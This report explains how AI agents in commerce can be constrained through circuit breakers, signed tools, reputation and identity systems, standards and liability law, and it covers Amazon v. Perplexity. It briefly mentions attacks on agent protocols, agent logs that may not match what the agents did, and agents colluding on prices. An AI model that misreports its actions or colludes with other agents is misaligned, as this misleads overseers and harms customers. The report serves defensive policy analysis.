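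A company can also limit how much it risks. Suppose a shop lets its purchasing agent spend up to $200 with any new supplier. A fraudster posing as twenty suppliers could take $4,000. A second limit of $1,000 a day across all new suppliers would cap the daily loss, however many names the fraudster used. But once the agent reached that limit, it would have to turn away honest new suppliers too.

The company can also treat what its agent reads from outside tools as data and remove anything that looks like an instruction. It can hire testers to play a hostile counterparty before the agent meets a real one. If something goes wrong, the company can withdraw its agent.

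### How a circuit breaker works

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts activity automatically when a measurement passes a limit. An owner can apply one to a single agent, and a platform can apply one to everybody who uses it. It works in four steps:

1. Software counts something over a fixed period, such as purchases per hour, total spending or calls to a tool.
2. It compares the count with the limit.
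3. If the count is too high, it blocks certain actions. It might block new purchases but still let the agent cancel old ones.
4. A person or a second rule decides when the agent may resume.

The limit is hard to set. Suppose an agent works around the clock and makes an average of 20 purchases an hour, at random times. With a limit of 30, it would exceed the limit by chance about once every three days, and the breaker would interrupt normal business each time. With a limit of 40, that would happen about once in four and a half years, but a faulty agent could make ten more bad purchases before the breaker stopped it. Neither limit would work in the week before Christmas if the normal rate rose to 60. The owner could raise the limit for that week, but an attacker could choose the same week to get more bad purchases through.

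Limits on single agents also don't prevent problems that arise only from many agents' combined actions, such as a rush to one energy supplier in which each agent switches just once. Someone would have to measure all the switching together to detect the rush, and in an open environment there may be no one able to do that. Separate circuit breakers can make things worse if they all trip at once, as trading firms' automatic pauses did in the flash crash.

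Halting activity across several platforms would require their operators to agree. Reid and colleagues point out that the components of such a halt are familiar from stock exchanges and from the teams that coordinate responses to cyberattacks. But nobody has brought the operators together, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped everyone's business. A false alarm could leave buyers waiting for goods they have paid for because the sellers' agents can no longer ship them.

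### What platforms and registries can do

Agents often find their tools in public registries, so a registry can protect many owners at once. A tool's publisher can *sign* each release with a secret key. An agent uses the matching public key to check that the release came from that publisher and that nobody has changed it since.

A signature doesn't prove that a tool is safe, because an attacker who takes over the publisher's account may be able to sign releases too. So the registry also needs to revoke bad releases, and agents need to check for revocations before they use a tool. Reid and colleagues describe a scenario in which instructions from a compromised tool reach dozens of organisations within hours, so an agent that checked for revocations once a day could easily be too late.

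Platforms can also collect ratings, so that an agent can find out how a stranger treated others. *Reputation* can replace some of the trust that comes from knowing a counterparty. MIT's Project NANDA, for example, is building a registry that records agents' accuracy, timeliness and past incidents across many operators. Agents can distort such a system in several ways:

- A seller can mount a Sybil attack, creating extra identities that praise it.
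- A seller with a bad record can abandon its name and return under a new one.
- A seller can behave well on small deals and then cheat on a large one.
- Language models that summarise other agents' experiences tend to give praise too much weight and criticism too little.
- Well-known agents attract more business and therefore more ratings, even if a newcomer is better.

The third trick can pay even when every rating is honest. Suppose a seller makes $3 on each of 200 small sales and then takes $5,000 for a generator it never sends. Reputation deters this only if future sales under that name are worth more than $5,000 to the seller. If a new name is free and buyers trust newcomers, the old one is worth very little. Buyers can respond by distrusting all newcomers, but that makes it harder for honest ones to get started.

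Reid and colleagues conclude that a reputation system for agents would need to resist fake identities and actively encourage complaints. They found no system in use that did either.

### How a verified identity defeats a Sybil attack

The usual remedy for fake identities is to connect every agent to a person or company that somebody has checked:

1. An issuer verifies the principal, for example from official documents, and gives it a single root credential.
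2. The principal uses this to register its agents. Each agent gets its own credential, which shows who its principal is.
3. A counterparty checks that the credential is genuine and still valid.
4. The reputation system groups ratings by principal, and ignores any that principals give their own agents.

Suppose a dishonest seller registers 50 agents that all praise its sales agent, while an honest rival has good ratings from 12 customers. The dishonest seller wins 50 to 12 if the system counts agents, but loses 0 to 12 if the system counts independent principals, because all 50 agents belong to the seller. A principal may still run many agents, as Moltbook's owners did, but others can see which agents belong to it.

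The attack is still possible, but it costs more. If people will rent out their credentials for $20 each, 50 false endorsements cost $1,000. An attacker can also take over other people's agents, which have genuine credentials.

Many agents will have no credential. An AI company can issue credentials to agents on its own platform, but it has little reason to vouch for an agent someone runs on a home computer with free software. A shop that turns such agents away loses their owners' business. If it treats them the same as agents with credentials, an attacker can avoid the scheme by using an agent without one.

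Revoking a credential is also difficult, because the issuer may not know everyone who might check it. A credential that expires after an hour instead of 30 days gives a thief less time to use it. But an agent that runs for 30 days then has to renew its credential 720 times, and it may have to stop work whenever the issuer is offline.

Verified identity also threatens privacy. If every agent reveals the person it acts for, shops can combine their records and learn that someone who bought a tent from one shop bought medicine from another. An issuer could instead give each person a different pseudonym for every site. Each site could still count that person only once, but two sites couldn't match their records. But a cheat's bad reputation would no longer carry over from one site to another.

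Whoever runs an identity system for AI agents gains power over everyone who needs it, because they can charge high fees or refuse a competitor. Websites also gain power, since they can easily exclude an agent that identifies itself. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reported that the AI company Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block its shopping assistant. Owners may keep their agents anonymous for commercial reasons, even if they don't plan to deceive anyone.

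### Standards and guidance in late 2026

Standards already exist for digital identifiers that need no central authority and for credentials that others can verify. But according to Reid and colleagues, there is no issuer that everyone trusts. Websites had a similar problem with the certificates that secure their connections, until the organisation Let's Encrypt began issuing them automatically and for free. No one has done the same for agents, and doing so would be harder, because Let's Encrypt only has to check who controls a web address.

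Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets shops and banks recognise when an AI agent has made a purchase for a cardholder. It works because Mastercard sets the rules for its card network, so it covers only the agents and shops that join.

NIST, the US standards agency, is still at an early stage in its work on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper published on 5 February, proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST launched a wider programme on agents 12 days later, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. One of its authors was scheduled to discuss the feedback and next steps on 10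 November, according to the conference listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

Shared protocols for agent communication are more developed. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent connects them to each other. Such protocols specify how to send a message, but they don't establish whether its content can be trusted. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an analysis by the Chinese company Tencent that identified several ways to attack systems that use these protocols, including impersonating a server to steal access keys.

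The Singapore report, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also compares official guidance on agents. Governments increasingly describe the same dangers. A Chinese standards committee lists deadlock, overloaded resources and false claims that spread between agents. Singapore's own framework and joint guidance from several cybersecurity agencies warn of failures that cascade from one agent to another.

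There is less agreement on who must act. The report recommends that developers set rules for how agents delegate work and share information, and that deployers test for failures that appear only when agents interact. It treats system-wide safety controls as a shared responsibility, on the grounds that no single party can ensure agents are safe. That is probably true, but each party can easily leave shared work to the others, and most of the guidance includes no penalty for this.

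### Should common infrastructure come early?

Supporters of early action worry that habits will become fixed before rules are in place. SIPRI argues that the chance to shape how agents interact may soon pass, and that adding safety measures to a widely used technology is often expensive. Wibowo and Polyzos draw the same lesson from the internet, whose designers did not build in security from the start. They want an open network of agents to have common protocols, a way to register and find agents, checks on the tools agents use, and oversight of the whole network.

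On the other hand, a standard written now could soon be outdated. A poor one could also spread the same weakness to every agent that follows it, or protect the companies that wrote it. Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025), in *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, observed that developers were rapidly redesigning agents' structure and protocols, so security would have to develop alongside them. Even so, they don't recommend waiting. They call for a shared description of an agent's parts, which would give security researchers a common vocabulary while leaving developers free to choose how to build each part.

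When to set a standard depends largely on how hard it would be to reverse. Almost any future agent will need an accountable principal and some way to cancel a stolen credential, so there is a good case for settling these early. Nobody yet knows how to calculate a reliable reputation score or where to set a circuit breaker for a whole market. Standards for these should be easy to change, and a trial on a few platforms would be a safer start than a universal rule.

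### Who pays when two agents cause one loss?

Governments can decide who pays for harm, which gives companies a reason to prevent it. Suppose a farmer keeps $30,000 worth of strawberries in a cold store at 2°C, and they spoil above 8°C. The storage company's agent turns off the cooling for an hour when electricity is expensive, which warms the room by 3°C. A delivery company's agent sometimes keeps the doors open for an hour to load several lorries, which warms it by 4°C. Either action alone is harmless, but one evening both happen at once, the room reaches 9°C, and the strawberries spoil.

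In a *negligence* claim, the farmer would generally have to show that a company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the damage. Causation may be easier to show, because the strawberries would have survived if either agent had acted differently. It is harder to show that either company should have foreseen how the agents' actions would combine.

One well-known American test compares the cost of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

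*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose the two events have a 2% chance of coinciding in a year, so the expected annual loss is 0.02 × $30,000 = $600. If a temperature check would cost either company $200 a year, both were careless by this test. Yet one check would have been enough, and each company could argue that the other should have paid for it. A court might divide the loss between them. In some places the farmer could recover all of it from one company, which would then have to seek the other company's share from it.

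The farmer also needs evidence, and each company has only its own agent's logs. A court can order both companies to hand over their logs, but Nichols and colleagues warn that logs written by agents may not match what the agents did, and that someone may alter them before anyone checks. Governments could help by requiring companies to keep reliable records and report serious incidents, even when their own agent followed its instructions.

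*Product liability* falls mainly on whoever made or sold the agents. The farmer would have to prove a defect but not carelessness, and might argue that an agent that turns off cooling without checking the temperature is defective. US courts have not treated software consistently as a product. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It also requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that connect to the product, which suits cases like this. But it excludes property that people use only for work, so it would not cover the farmer's strawberries. It could cover a patient injured by spoiled medicine from the same room.

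*Competition law* would apply to a different kind of joint loss. If two storage companies' agents kept fees high by matching each other, customers would pay too much, and neither agent could have caused this alone. American and European law both prohibit competitors from agreeing to fix prices, but generally allow a company to respond independently to a rival's public prices, even if customers pay more. Emails between the two agents proposing a minimum price would therefore be much stronger evidence of an agreement than matching prices, although a court would still have to decide whether an agent's promise counted as its owner's.

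In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) distinguishes between AI agent behavior that departs from accepted norms and behavior that is unlawful, and treats crimes as a subset of unlawful behavior. One of his examples of the first kind is two agents that collude to distort market prices without clearly breaking the law. In such cases, a regulator may need new rules before it can act, even if it has strong evidence.

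### Amazon v. Perplexity

Courts have also begun to decide whether an agent may enter another company's website. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its online store, tried to block it, and sued Perplexity in November 2025.

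In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to stop its assistant from entering customers' Amazon accounts while Amazon's case against the company continued. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quoted her finding that the assistant had the customers' permission but not Amazon's.

The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, cancelled that order on 4 August. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the reasoning. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking, and on a similar Californian law. The judges held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, because its servers never communicated with them directly. In their view, the user had accessed the computers, using the assistant as a tool. The court also worried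 that a ruling for Amazon could make ordinary customers criminally liable.

The ruling is narrow. The court said it was not creating new rules for AI agents, and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. A court might also rule differently on an agent that connected to Amazon directly from its developer's servers, although a customer might not notice any difference between the two kinds of agent.

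On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected a further request from Amazon and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed a revised complaint against Perplexity and blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, as Constantin (2026) reported on 21 September in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Both moves relied on contract law instead of hacking law, a change from Amazon's earlier approach.

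Amazon argues that its customers have agreed to conditions that forbid unauthorised agents. It also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta has said that Muse can't see passwords. If the contract argument succeeds, the customer may be the one who broke the agreement, despite having no control over how Muse identifies itself.
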